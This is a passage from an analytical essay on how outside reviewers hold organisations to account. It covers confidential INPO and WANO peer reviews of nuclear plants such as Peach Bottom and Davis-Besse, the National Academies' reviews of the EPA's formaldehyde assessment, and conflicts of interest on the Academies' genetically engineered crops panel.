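The first is a rating. After each review, INPO placed the plant in a performance category, the lowest of which was 5, or "marginal", and discussed the result with the company's most senior executives. A chief executive can easily delegate a long list of findings but is unlikely to misread a rating of 5. WANO adopted a similar system after Fukushima. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), it gives each plant a confidential numerical rating of its safety relative to the rest of the industry worldwide. Wahlström and his colleagues had advised WANO to avoid anything that could be read as a ranking of plants, but Prozesky thought the number made members more accountable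 and called peer pressure a huge part of what makes WANO work.

Insurance is another source of pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insured Peach Bottom on condition that the owner direct INPO to send the insurer every evaluation report on the company's reactors, and the owner did so in November 1984. At least one reader outside the company therefore had money at stake. Federal rules required the company to carry property insurance, and NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1988) records that the regulator published a rule in August 1987 raising the amount of cover. It is hard to tell how much difference NEIL's access to the reports made, since INPO's correspondence with the company mentions no threat to raise premiums or withdraw cover.

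The regulator is the third. The NRC had its own inspectors and could fine a company or close its plant. A chief executive who ignored a private warning from INPO risked the NRC finding the same problem and taking enforcement action. This is more or less what happened at Peach Bottom.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both of its reactors at Peach Bottom after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out INPO's dealings with the company in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of its board. The letter is marked "private & confidential" but is public because Austin forwarded it to the NRC, whose copy carries a freedom-of-information reference.

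By the time of the shutdown, INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly managed. In December 1984 its team found clear evidence of declining performance. INPO told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer that managers were unwilling to confront or correct their staff, and that plant managers believed head office might overrule them if they took strong action. It shared these points separately because it kept "subjective" comments out of its evaluation reports. NEIL was entitled to the reports, but it may not have seen these comments, which were the most useful part of the diagnosis.

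INPO brought the next review forward to December 1985 and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to Everett that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". He wrote again after a meeting at which the company's managers were defensive. In April 1986 he met Everett and the chief operating officer privately about an error with the control rods. Operators at Peach Bottom had not been trained on similar errors at other plants. In October 1986 another review found some improvement, and INPO raised the rating to 4.

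Five months later the plant was closed. An internal investigation then heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision and poor discipline, but its reviewers had not discovered the sleeping. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting team. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. These engineers saw the sleeping, reported it to the company's management without result, and then went to the NRC. At Japan's Hamaoka plant, too, insiders revealed what reviewers had missed, in that case manipulated earthquake data.

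In June 1986 the NRC also fined the company $200,000 over errors by four licensed operators and wrote to Everett about the staff's complacency. The NRC's chairman met him privately that November. The company was therefore ignoring its peers and its regulator for at least nine months before the shutdown.

The shutdown did not immediately change the company's attitude. At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. The plan treated the trouble as a problem at one plant. Pate told the board committee in August 1987 that the cause was at head office and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The chief operating officer disputed this and cited an outside consultant. The next day the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems did originate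 at head office and that he had told the company so weeks earlier. At a public meeting on 14 September, the NRC's commissioners also refused to accept that the plant alone was to blame.

INPO reviewed the plant again that month and put it back in the lowest category. When its team presented further findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

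In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and the company eventually let an INPO manager read the file at its headquarters. The file consisted of about seven inches of interview notes with no written analysis. Witnesses described video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate concluded that conditions had been worse than management had told INPO, and called them "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

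In his January letter, Pate wrote that the plant manager, shift supervisors and operators had been removed from their jobs or otherwise held to account, but that apparently nobody at head office had. He doubted that the same managers would do better in new positions. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and every member of the board, and to make it available to the NRC's most senior officials.

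Eighteen days later, Austin told the NRC that the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the senior nuclear managers accepted full responsibility. He maintained that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues. By then the company was looking outside for a senior officer to lead its nuclear work. It had also hired 29 people from elsewhere and put a veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site. Two senior executives responsible for nuclear power had already retired at the end of 1986. Correspondence from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that Joseph Paquette had replaced Everett as chief executive by August 1988.

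INPO probably deserves some of the credit for the change in top management, since Pate took the case against head office directly to the board. But his private warnings from 1984 to 1986 had achieved little. The NRC kept the reactors closed, and its chairman, Lando Zech (1988), said that restarting them would require substantial changes at all levels of the company. The NRC also fined Philadelphia Electric and some of its employees. The company's fine was the largest the NRC had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988). INPO's advice had more influence once the company needed permission to restart the reactors.

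INPO and the NRC also differed over the remedy. The NRC wanted stronger independent checks on the plant, and the company responded with quality controllers on every shift, a larger review board and outside experts to advise the directors. Pate thought some of these measures were necessary but excessive as a whole, and he feared they would weaken the managers who ought to be in charge. He suggested that resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might not have learned of the sleeping when it did.

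### Davis-Besse and Fukushima Daiichi

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity next to it. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, was still doing so. Congress's audit office, the GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue at a US nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

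The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. Since at least 1996 the company had restarted the plant after every refuelling without properly evaluating the boric acid deposits on the reactor lid. Engineers had proposed openings that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean, but managers voided the first request and deferred the second at least eleven times. Some staff also knew the warning signs. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer gave a talk on an earlier corrosion problem at the plant, in which rust-coloured deposits had turned out to be a sign of serious damage. There had been red-brown deposits on the reactor lid a year before the talk.

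The task force blamed the NRC and the wider industry as well as the plant. In the 1990s groups of companies with similar reactors assured the NRC that routine inspections would reveal acid damage long before it became dangerous. But Davis-Besse's group never checked whether its members were doing what they had promised. INPO's reviews might have checked this, since its teams go to a plant and watch the work.

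Outsiders can't easily establish what INPO had concluded about Davis-Besse before the discovery. Its evaluations are confidential, and the task force did not name INPO in its three main explanations of why nobody prevented the damage. INPO's reviewers may have missed the deposits, reported them and been ignored, or identified a wider safety problem at the plant without looking at the lid. Each possibility would call for a different reform. If the reviewers missed the deposits, INPO needed better inspections. If the company ignored a warning, more outsiders needed to know about it, as at Peach Bottom.

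In a confidential report to operators in late 2002, INPO blamed the damage on the plant putting production ahead of safety, and warned that this could be a broader problem in the industry. The public learned of the warning because someone leaked the report to the New York Times. INPO's spokesman would not discuss the details with Ideastream Public Media. The owner, FirstEnergy, paid $28 million in fines and restarted the plant in 2004. The NRC continued extra inspections there until 2009, when it was satisfied that the company had dealt with its organisational problems.

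Even less is public about WANO's reviews of TEPCO before March 2011. WANO stated in February 2010 that it had reviewed every commercial plant, which implies that it had visited Fukushima Daiichi at least once. The statement does not show when a team went there, what it found or whether TEPCO followed its advice.

Still, WANO could probably have done its job well without addressing the tsunami risk. A commission that WANO set up after the accident found that the design basis of plants, the events a plant must be built to withstand, had been outside WANO's scope. A review team could therefore watch operators follow their procedures perfectly at a site with inadequate flood defences. Severe accidents also received less attention than they do now. In 2003, Wahlström and his colleagues had listed emergency preparedness among the ten areas of a full review, but it was not among the six that every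 review had to cover. After Fukushima, WANO expanded its work on both subjects.

Nuclear Engineering International asked Prozesky whether the reformed WANO would have caught the problems at Fukushima. He said it would have a better chance, because reviewers now take account of a plant's design. That seems fair, but according to Nuclear Plant Journal, WANO still does not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it. Reviewers look at whether a plant properly manages the features that its designers considered necessary for safety, so somebody else has to notice if the designers assumed too small a tsunami.

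TEPCO has since become more open about its dealings with WANO. In WANO's *TEPCO strengthens its independent nuclear safety oversight*, Takashi Sato, a former head of the company's internal safety oversight office, describes how the office used WANO's guidance to assess itself and discussed the results with visiting experts. This revealed gaps in the office's training and reporting. TEPCO set up the office in 2013, so Sato's account doesn't help in judging the earlier reviews.

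### Should the reports be public?

The dispute over publication began inside WANO. At a conference in Russia in June 2012, its president, Vladimir Asmolov, said WANO should release its peer reviews to improve transparency. Jacques Regaldo, a former executive of the French utility EDF who became WANO's chairman in March 2013, told Dalrymple that this would not happen soon. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," he said. He argued that confidentiality builds trust among members and makes them more open with one another.

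The records from Peach Bottom partly support Regaldo. Pate told the directors that their executives were defensive and that the company's culture came from the top. The IAEA's published 2007 report on Japan's regulator contains nothing so direct. Wahlström and his colleagues saw a similar contrast between WANO's reports and the IAEA's mission reports on nuclear plants, which often become public and tend to be "quite diplomatic". They worried that publication might also lead plants to compete for good reviews instead of learning from critical ones.

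Confidentiality does not guarantee candour. Philadelphia Electric was assured of privacy and still kept its internal investigation from INPO until Pate insisted. WANO's confidential reports are not always as frank as they could be either. In 2003 its team leaders were supposed to soften blunt statements, and reports were never to criticise individuals. Publication, meanwhile, does not always prevent a harsh verdict. Ontario Hydro in Canada put the full text of a review of all its nuclear plants online, even though the findings had led it to shut several of them for long periods. However, the company had commissioned that review itself, which is different from admitting a team of competitors' employees who will publish whatever they find.

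Prozesky gave Nuclear Engineering International another argument for secrecy. WANO measures plants against excellence, he said, while national regulators make sure that plants meet minimum standards. On this view, the public can rely on the regulator and does not need WANO's reports. The argument depends on how good the regulator is, and in Japan the parliamentary inquiry found that the industry had captured the regulator. Peach Bottom had also fallen far below any minimum standard, and INPO knew a good deal about why before the NRC closed the plant.

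Pate's letter suggests a compromise, which is to give reports only to a small group that can put pressure on the company. In January 1988 that group was the directors, the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator, who all needed to read the letter. Sharing reports with such a group would probably reduce candour less than giving them to newspapers. WANO moved in this direction in September 2012, when it signed an agreement to exchange information with the IAEA. However, an organisation in the IAEA's position cannot tell the public what it has read, so citizens would have to trust it as well as the reviewing body.

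Secrecy also makes it hard to know how well the system works. WANO publishes industry-wide performance indicators, which Prozesky says have improved steadily since WANO was founded. But plants also changed over those decades because of new equipment, stricter regulation and the lessons of several accidents. To separate the effect of peer review, a researcher would need to know which plants received poor ratings, what the reviewers asked for and what the plants did next. WANO and INPO have this information, but outsiders mostly see individual cases after a leak, a lawful disclosure or an accident, and these may not be typical.

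### What WANO does now

WANO describes the current cycle as a review every four years with a follow-up after two. Since Fukushima it has also reviewed company headquarters, to see how decisions made there affect safety at the plants, as they had at Peach Bottom a generation earlier. By 2018 every member had received at least one of these reviews, and companies must now have one every six years. New plants receive a separate review before they start up. WANO's staff grew after the accident to handle the extra work, from 170 in 2011 to a planned total of nearly 400 in 2014. Some are permanent, and others are on loan from member companies for two years at a time.

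Members can also meet part of their obligation through other organisations' reviews, which can count towards the four-year cycle if WANO is satisfied that they are as rigorous as its own. WANO has been working on this with INPO, the IAEA and JANSI, a Japanese industry body. INPO and WANO are closely linked. At an NRC conference, Bob Willard introduced himself as both the president of INPO and the vice chairman of WANO's Atlanta centre (NRC, *Special Plenary Session Transcript*, 2026).

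WANO also assesses its own offices every four years and checks on their progress after two. It had completed its first peer review of the London headquarters and the regional centres shortly before Dalrymple's interview in 2013, but Regaldo would not share those results either.

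## The National Academies' reviews of the EPA's formaldehyde assessment

Unlike INPO and WANO, the National Academies publish their reports, so anyone with a stake in the outcome can read a committee's criticisms. Between 2010 and 2023 the Academies twice reviewed a draft assessment of formaldehyde by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and between those reviews they also reviewed the programme that had produced it. The EPA began updating the assessment in 1998 and finished in 2024.

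### How a study runs

A study usually begins when a sponsor, often a federal agency, wants a question answered and will pay for the work. According to the National Academies, their staff and board members then work with the sponsor on a "statement of task", which sets out the questions, and agree on the study's length and cost. An executive committee of the governing board must approve the task, the work plan and the budget.

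The Academies then choose a committee of outside experts. They exclude anyone with a conflict of interest unless no expert without one is available. Appointments are provisional at first, and the public has 20 days to comment on them, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The committee hears from the sponsor and other interested parties, then deliberates and drafts its report in private.

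Before publication, a second group of experts, whose identities the committee does not know, reviews the draft. The National Academies ask these reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, neither the sponsor nor the public may receive the report until this review is over.

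The sponsor therefore does not control the findings, but it does help to frame the question. This early influence lasts because the outside reviewers also check that the report stays within the statement of task. A sponsor that would rather avoid a subject can try to keep it out of the task.

The front matter of *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011) shows who took part in the first formaldehyde study. The National Research Council, then the Academies' operating arm, ran the study, and the EPA paid for it under a contract. The committee had 15 members, mostly from universities, and 13 outsiders reviewed its draft. A standing board planned and oversaw the study. Its members included employees of Dow Chemical, DuPont, the American Chemistry Council (the chemical industry's trade association) and two environmental groups, the Environmental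 Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC).

### What the EPA was assessing

Manufacturers use formaldehyde in the resins that hold plywood and particle board together. Cars, stoves and cigarettes give it off, and the human body makes small amounts. The EPA assesses such chemicals through its Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which it set up in 1985. In an IRIS assessment, the EPA judges what harm a chemical can do and usually estimates the size of the risk.

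For effects other than cancer, the agency sets a reference concentration, an estimate of how much of an inhaled chemical people could breathe continuously for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The agency picks a study, uses it to work out a concentration at which the harm starts to matter, and divides this by "uncertainty factors". A factor of 3, for example, can allow for people who are more sensitive than those in the study. For cancer, the agency calculates the unit risk, the estimated extra risk from inhaling one unit of the chemical, such as one microgram per cubic metre of air. If risk rises in a straight line with exposure, multiplying the unit risk by the concentration gives the extra risk. Scientists often disagree about whether risk rises this way at low doses.

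Federal and state agencies rely on both numbers to set limits, although neither is a regulation. The choice of one study over another can therefore cost or save manufacturers a lot of money.

### How the review came about

This account of the 2011 review comes largely from ProPublica's *How Senator David Vitter Battled Formaldehyde Link to Cancer*, for which ProPublica obtained letters under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2004 Senator James Inhofe persuaded the EPA to delay its revision until the National Cancer Institute had fuller results from a study of nearly 25,000 workers. The results, published in May 2009, showed that workers with higher exposure had a 78 percent greater risk of leukaemia than those with lower exposure. The Formaldehyde Council, an industry group, disputed the findings and called for a full review by the Academies.

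In June, Senator David Vitter of Louisiana urged the EPA to ask for a National Academies review. The agency replied that its own Science Advisory Board could review the assessment in 12 to 16 months for about $200,000. An Academies review took 18 to 24 months on average and cost $800,000 to $1 million. Vitter then blocked Paul Anastas's nomination to head the EPA's research office. "This is not the time for more delay," an EPA spokeswoman said in September. On 23 December the agency's head, Lisa Jackson, agreed to send the draft to the Academies on a compressed timetable, and Vitter released the nomination the next day.

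Vitter had taken money from people and companies with an interest in the outcome. The Formaldehyde Council's lobbyist gave him $2,400, the legal maximum for one election, on the day the cancer study came out. In December a plastics trade association hosted a fundraiser for him, six days before Jackson gave way. His spokesman did not answer ProPublica's questions about these ties. He had earlier defended the review as a way to get "absolutely reliable information" to the public, since many people in Louisiana had fallen ill in government trailers contaminated with formaldehyde after Hurricane Katrina. He also produced letters showing that three Democratic lawmakers wanted the review and that an EPA official had promised, in the last week of the Bush administration, to consult the Academies.

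According to the preface to the committee's report, which mentions none of this, the EPA asked for the review because the issues were complex and regulators would use the result. Formally, the agency invited its reviewers, as Japan's regulator did, but only after a senator had held up one of its senior appointments for three months.

### What the committee found in 2011

The committee met four times between June and December 2010. The National Research Council had asked it to review the EPA's draft, not to write a rival assessment. It therefore examined whether the agency's conclusions followed from the evidence the agency had presented, and did not search the literature itself or recommend its own numbers.

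In the summary of its report, the National Research Council committee complained that the EPA's draft of roughly 1,000 pages contained little about its methods beyond a short introductory chapter. The committee found no clear criteria for choosing studies, judging their quality or weighing them against one another. In some passages the EPA assumed that formaldehyde reacts so quickly in the nose that it goes no further, while in others it relied on formaldehyde travelling through the body to help explain effects elsewhere. One asthma study that the agency used had probably counted wheezing from infections in young children as asthma. The EPA had also rejected a biological model of how formaldehyde causes cancer after changing the model's inputs in ways that the committee thought were sometimes extreme. The committee wanted the agency to run the model and compare the output with its own results.

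The most important disagreement was over leukaemia. The committee thought formaldehyde was unlikely to reach the blood intact, except perhaps at very high concentrations, and nobody had established how it could otherwise cause cancer in the bone marrow. The committee wrote that the draft's conclusions on leukaemia and related cancers appeared to rest on "a subjective view of the overall data". It did not conclude that formaldehyde is harmless to the marrow, but told the EPA to state its criteria and make the argument again. It also said the agency's decision to calculate a unit risk for leukaemia was defensible under EPA guidelines.

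The committee also agreed with much of the draft. It accepted that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose, nasal cavity and upper throat. It said the EPA did not appear to have missed any important study and had reasonably chosen the National Cancer Institute's data for the cancer calculations.

*NAS Reviewers Slam EPA's Formaldehyde Assessment*, a news item carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that the panel had "panned" the draft and was likely to delay the EPA further. The National Toxicology Program, a federal body that publishes an official list of carcinogens, reasoned that the review had limited bearing on its own decision to list formaldehyde because the committee had not assessed the hazard independently.

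### Advice on reforming IRIS

Academies committees had already criticised the EPA for the same faults in weighing evidence, in 2006 on dioxin and in 2010 on the solvent tetrachloroethylene. The formaldehyde committee therefore added a final chapter on how the agency could write better assessments of any chemical.

Its advice drew on systematic review, a method common in medicine. Researchers first write down how they will search for studies and which ones they will include. They judge each study of a given type by the same checklist, put the results in standard tables and use fixed wording to describe the strength of the evidence. Other scientists can then follow every step and see where they would have decided differently.

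The EPA had announced its own reform of IRIS in 2009. The National Research Council pointed out that six steps of the new process were about reviewing a draft, while the agency explained little about how it would write one. The committee considered the writing more important, because more rounds of review would keep finding the same faults if the agency did not change how it worked.

The committee expected these reforms to take several years and told the EPA that it should not delay the formaldehyde assessment until they were done. It also cited the agency's own overhaul of its reviews of air quality standards as an example, which took about two years.

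### Congress takes up the advice

The committee had offered its chapter as suggestions, in case the EPA wanted to change. Members of Congress wanted to know whether it would, and in July the House Science Committee (2011) held a hearing, prompted partly by the report. It noted that the Academies had made some of these criticisms before. In December, a House report accompanying the annual spending law directed that the EPA "shall incorporate, as appropriate" the chapter's recommendations. Congress also asked the Academies to check the agency's progress.

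For the National Research Council's *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014), a new committee looked at the EPA's plans and at recent drafts on other chemicals, and held a workshop on methods for weighing evidence. The EPA had shortened and reorganised its assessments, adopted standard tables, drafted a handbook and created teams to keep assessments consistent. The committee concluded that the changes were "substantial improvements".

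The EPA had checklists for study quality but still had no method for judging a study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design skewed the results. It also had no set procedure for combining evidence from human, animal and cell studies into a single conclusion. The National Research Council praised the EPA for consulting outsiders earlier, but warned that this could favour groups with the money and scientists to respond, and suggested technical help for other groups.

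Congress followed up again in late 2014 by asking for an account of how the EPA was carrying out the newer recommendations, which the EPA (2015) supplied. In another report to Congress that year, the EPA wrote that it agreed with the 2011 advice and was "fully implementing" it. Congress did more to follow up than Japan's parliament did with the IAEA's 2007 advice, which supports the argument that a panel needs a reader with power. Earlier Academies committees had given the EPA similar advice with much less effect.

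### The second draft and its fate

The EPA did not publish a new draft on formaldehyde until 2022, after suspending work on the assessment for a time during the first Trump administration. Before the draft came out, the agency told the American Chemistry Council that it had rewritten the assessment to respond fully to the Academies' earlier reports. The American Chemistry Council (2022) feared that the EPA meant to narrow the coming review so that nobody would check the new draft against the old criticisms. It therefore disputed the committee's statement of task before the committee started work.

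Jonathan Samet, an epidemiologist, chaired both the 2011 committee and the new one. In March 2023 the industry sent him the American Chemistry Council's *Summary of Insufficient U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Responses to the Recommendations* (2023), which argued that the agency had still not done what his first committee asked.

The committee reported later that year and disagreed. It found that the draft responded to "the broad intent" of the 2011 report and that the evidence supported the agency's conclusions on hazard and risk. But it wanted the EPA to make sure that readers "can find and follow methods used in each step". The American Chemistry Council cited this request, counted nine other recommendations on transparency and related issues, and accused the committee of dismissing unresolved criticisms. The industry has an interest in that interpretation, but the committee's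 complaint about methods does sound like a milder version of the one from 2011.

The EPA's final assessment, issued in August 2024, concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancer in people and that children are especially vulnerable to respiratory harm. It was 926 pages long, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA's Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*, so the agency had done little to follow the 2011 advice on length.

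Around the turn of the year, the EPA used the IRIS numbers in a separate evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, and found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk to health. After the change of administration, the agency proposed in December 2025 to keep that finding but drop both numbers. Zaleski (2026) explains in *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* that the EPA cited concerns from two of its other advisory committees that the numbers did not reflect the best available science. The agency also cited an executive order on "gold standard science".

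The new proposal would rely mainly on the concentration at which formaldehyde irritates the eyes, nose and throat. This would allow employers to expose workers to higher levels, according to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation Of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift In Regulatory Priorities*. California and other states object that levels too low to irritate anyone could still cause harm over many years. Public comment closed on 2 February 2026, and the agency was still considering the draft afterwards.

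The EPA set the IRIS numbers aside by quoting different experts, not by rejecting expert review. An authority with several panels can usually find one that supports what it wants to do, especially if the panels have answered slightly different questions. Bovens's problem of many eyes then works to the authority's advantage.

The IRIS programme has also lost its home in the EPA's research office, which Anastas had been waiting to lead in 2009. The agency announced in July 2025 that it would close the office. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported in August that the agency's latest air pollution data also left out the cancer risk estimates that communities had used for decades. An earlier edition of the data had ranked formaldehyde far above every other toxic air pollutant for cancer risk.

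### Better methods or delay?

Supporters of the Academies' work can point out that the 2011 committee identified specific faults, the EPA accepted the advice and changed its procedures, and two later committees found improvement. Some of the credit belongs elsewhere, since systematic review was already spreading from medicine and the EPA had its own reform under way. But the new tables, handbook and teams closely match the 2011 recommendations, and the agency had produced drafts with similar faults for years. The American Chemistry Council, the main dissenter, disputes how far the EPA has followed the advice, but not the advice itself.

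Others consider the review a delaying tactic. "Delay means money," James Huff of the National Institute for Environmental Health Sciences told ProPublica. He said companies profit as long as the government holds off calling a chemical a known carcinogen. Peter Infante, a former federal official who had worked on identifying carcinogens, thought Vitter appeared to be putting industry before public health. NRDC's *Cancer-Causing Chemicals Have More Friends in Congress than You Do (part one)* calls Jackson's agreement with the senator a ransom. The EPA had made the same objection in 2009, before it gave in.

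The evidence on motive is strong but circumstantial. The industry wanted the slower and more expensive review, its lobbyist pushed for it, and the Formaldehyde Council publicly thanked Vitter for getting it. Vitter maintained that he was only holding the EPA to a promise made under the previous administration, according to SEJ's *EPA Research Head Confirmed After Vitter Deal*.

The committee finished its review in about a year, no longer than the EPA had expected its own board to take. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the agency rewrote the draft, and the committee had explicitly advised against holding up the formaldehyde assessment for the wider reforms. The EPA might also have faced the same criticisms from its own board and needed years to answer them. So the request for a review probably gained the industry a few months directly, and the findings gained it much more time by giving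 opponents of regulation a respectable reason to demand that the EPA start again.

Both readings can be right, because a lobbyist can want a review for bad reasons and the reviewers can still find real faults. The committee could have avoided helping the lobbyists only by keeping quiet about the faults, which would have been worse. It would have helped more if Congress, when it told the EPA to adopt the committee's methods, had also set a deadline for finishing the formaldehyde assessment.

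### Who pays the Academies

The EPA funded the 2011 committee, which still wrote a report that embarrassed the agency. A greater danger than bias is that future reviews won't be commissioned. An agency that dislikes a review can stop requesting them, and a government that dislikes the Academies in general can end requests from every department at once.

Something like this happened in 2025, when federal agencies cancelled many of their contracts with the Academies, which laid off staff as a result. The same year, the Academies used their own funds for a quick study of whether greenhouse gases endanger public health, while the EPA was proposing to withdraw its official finding that they do. The Republican chairman of the House oversight committee responded by opening an investigation into the study. Because the Academies paid for the study themselves, they could choose its question and timing.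 They could not do that often on private money if a typical review still costs close to the $800,000 to $1 million that the EPA quoted to Vitter.

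## Conflicts of interest on the National Academies' panel on genetically engineered crops

When the National Academies published a report on genetically engineered (GE) crops in May 2016, critics objected to who had written it, whereas other critics in the formaldehyde dispute had objected to who asked for the review. The 20 authors had to judge, among other things, whether GE crops harm health, create resistant weeds or hurt farmers in poor countries. Some of the scientists best able to answer those questions had patents on altered plants or took research money from companies with a stake in the answers. A panel on frontier AI could face the same difficulty. The crops panel is the best-documented case of how the Academies have handled it.

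### How Krimsky and Schwab searched

In *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017), Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab checked all 20 panel members for financial ties. Krimsky was a professor at Tufts University, and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that had complained to the Academies about the panel's membership in 2014. The group's position is a reason to read the paper closely, but most of the paper's sources are public.

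The Academies ask committee members to declare their interests on a confidential form, so Krimsky and Schwab had to use other sources. They searched members' CVs and online biographies, the funding statements in their journal articles, news stories, databases of links between scientists and companies, and the US patent database. The committee started work in late 2014, and the search covered 2012 to 2016.

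They counted a member as having a conflict if he or she had a patent or patent application on a GE crop or on a process for making one. Owning shares in a company with a stake in GE crops also counted, as did working for such a company, advising it, consulting for it, or receiving research money or supplies from it. (Donated seeds did not count.)

Krimsky and Schwab took these categories from the Academies' own 2003 policy but applied them more strictly. The Academies ignored investments of $10,000 or less, while Krimsky and Schwab set no minimum, because research suggests that even small gifts can influence people. They also looked back about three years, while the Academies asked only about current interests.

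### Six members out of twenty

Six members met at least one of the criteria. Five had research funding from companies and five had patents or patent applications, so four had both. All ten interests were on the side of GE crops. The closest any member came to an interest on the other side was advising an organic farm without pay. Stonyfield, a food company that campaigned for labels on GE food, partly funded the farm's apprenticeship programme.

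Krimsky and Schwab may have missed some ties because they could not see anyone's investments and most universities do not publish their researchers' grants. They also left out some ties that a looser definition would have included. For example, two of the six had consulted extensively for biotechnology companies, but Krimsky and Schwab did not count this work because the dates were unclear.

The crops report stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". Since 1997, federal law has allowed agencies to use an Academies committee's advice only if no member has a relevant conflict, or if the Academies have promptly disclosed the conflict and determined that it is unavoidable.

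According to Krimsky and Schwab, five of the six appeared to have conflicts even by the Academies' own rules, because their patents or grants were current while they served. The exception was Carol Mallory-Smith of Oregon State University, who had acknowledged support from the Scotts Company in a 2012 article.

The evidence on patents is weaker than it looks. The patents that the paper cites by number belong to universities and research foundations, not to the scientists named as inventors. Universities often give inventors a share of any licence fees. But Krimsky and Schwab did not establish whether anyone had licensed these patents or what the inventors earned from them, so some inventors may have earned nothing.

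The Academies had received some of this information before the committee first met, in a 2014 letter from Food & Water Watch that documented patents and research funding for two of the six. The version in the Academies' public file omits that documentation, and the Academies told Krimsky and Schwab that they do not release comments about a committee's composition to the public. The members also discussed one another's conflicts at their first meeting, but Krimsky and Schwab doubted that colleagues about to work together for more than a year would be candid.

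The Academies themselves also had ties to the industry. Foundations and the US Department of Agriculture paid for the crops report, but Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given the Academies up to $5 million. A Monsanto representative also sat on the board that helped oversee the study. The report listed the board's members but did not mention the companies' gifts.

### The Academies' reply

The National Academies (2017) responded in a statement on 1 March that every member had complied with their policy, and called it "unfair and disingenuous" for Krimsky and Schwab to apply a definition of their own. They also defended the committee's work, saying that it had reviewed about 1,000 publications, held three public meetings and 15 webinars, and posted online who had funded hundreds of the studies it cited.

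The committee's members later defended themselves in a letter to the Chronicle of Higher Education, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report ‘tainted’*. They pointed out that leaders of 15 academic societies, in fields from ecology to the ethics of science, had independently examined the report and endorsed it.

Krimsky and Schwab had complained that nobody told readers about the ties. Most of this reply answers a different charge, since a careful review of 1,000 publications does not show whether the Academies should have disclosed the ties. The claim that members complied with the policy does address the complaint, but outsiders cannot check it because the forms are confidential.

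The Academies had also made a different argument, that few people have the necessary expertise and so some conflict of interest must be tolerated. They used it to defend both the crops panel and a newer panel on biotechnology, Strom reported in *National Biotechnology Panel Faces New Conflict of Interest Questions* (New York Times, December 2016).

Krimsky and Schwab's findings partly support this. The six members they identified supplied all of the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. A committee without such people would have struggled to judge the technical evidence. But the other 14 members were therefore poorly placed to challenge the six on these subjects, and Krimsky and Schwab suspected that members with conflicts had written entire chapters.

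The argument that experts are scarce is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had a conflict. Scarcity can justify appointing someone with ties to the industry, but if a member's knowledge was so rare that the Academies had to accept a conflict, the 1997 law required them to disclose it.

### Did the ties affect the conclusions?

Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether the six members' conflicts of interest affected the report. They did not compare the chapters those members probably worked on with the rest of the report, or the report with one by a committee without such conflicts. They cited research showing that company-funded studies tend to favour the company, but that research is about individual studies, and a committee that must reach consensus on a large literature may behave differently.

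The report's findings on GE crops were mixed. As Philpott (2017) summarised it in *Just One Small Problem With This Major Report on GMO Safety*, nobody had shown that the crops threaten human health, but they had not discernibly raised yields. The finding on yields was unwelcome to the companies. Still, this does not rule out bias, which could affect what a committee emphasises or which questions it leaves out. The paper makes a good case that the Academies failed to disclose relevant ties, and the case is stronger for the grants than for the patents, but it gives no reason to reject any particular finding about the crops.

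### Three other panels

Critics have found similar ties on other Academies panels, but their counts are not strictly comparable because they used different definitions. BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims* reports that nine of the 19 members of a panel that reported on pain in 2011 had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2021) criticised a 14-member panel that studied the waste of medicines. The Academies had disclosed unavoidable conflicts for two members, but had not disclosed the industry ties of seven.

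The biotechnology panel was controversial before it reported. The Academies appointed its 13 members in April 2016, after the White House asked for advice on how to oversee the products of the next 15 years. They disclosed conflicts for two members, a Dow AgroSciences scientist and a professor with investments in a company that could benefit from the study. A spokesman told Strom that the Academies kept both because they could not find anyone else with the same expertise. Critics quoted by In These Times in *Biotech Reps and GMO Regs* counted at least six members with financial conflicts, including four whose conflicts the Academies had not disclosed.

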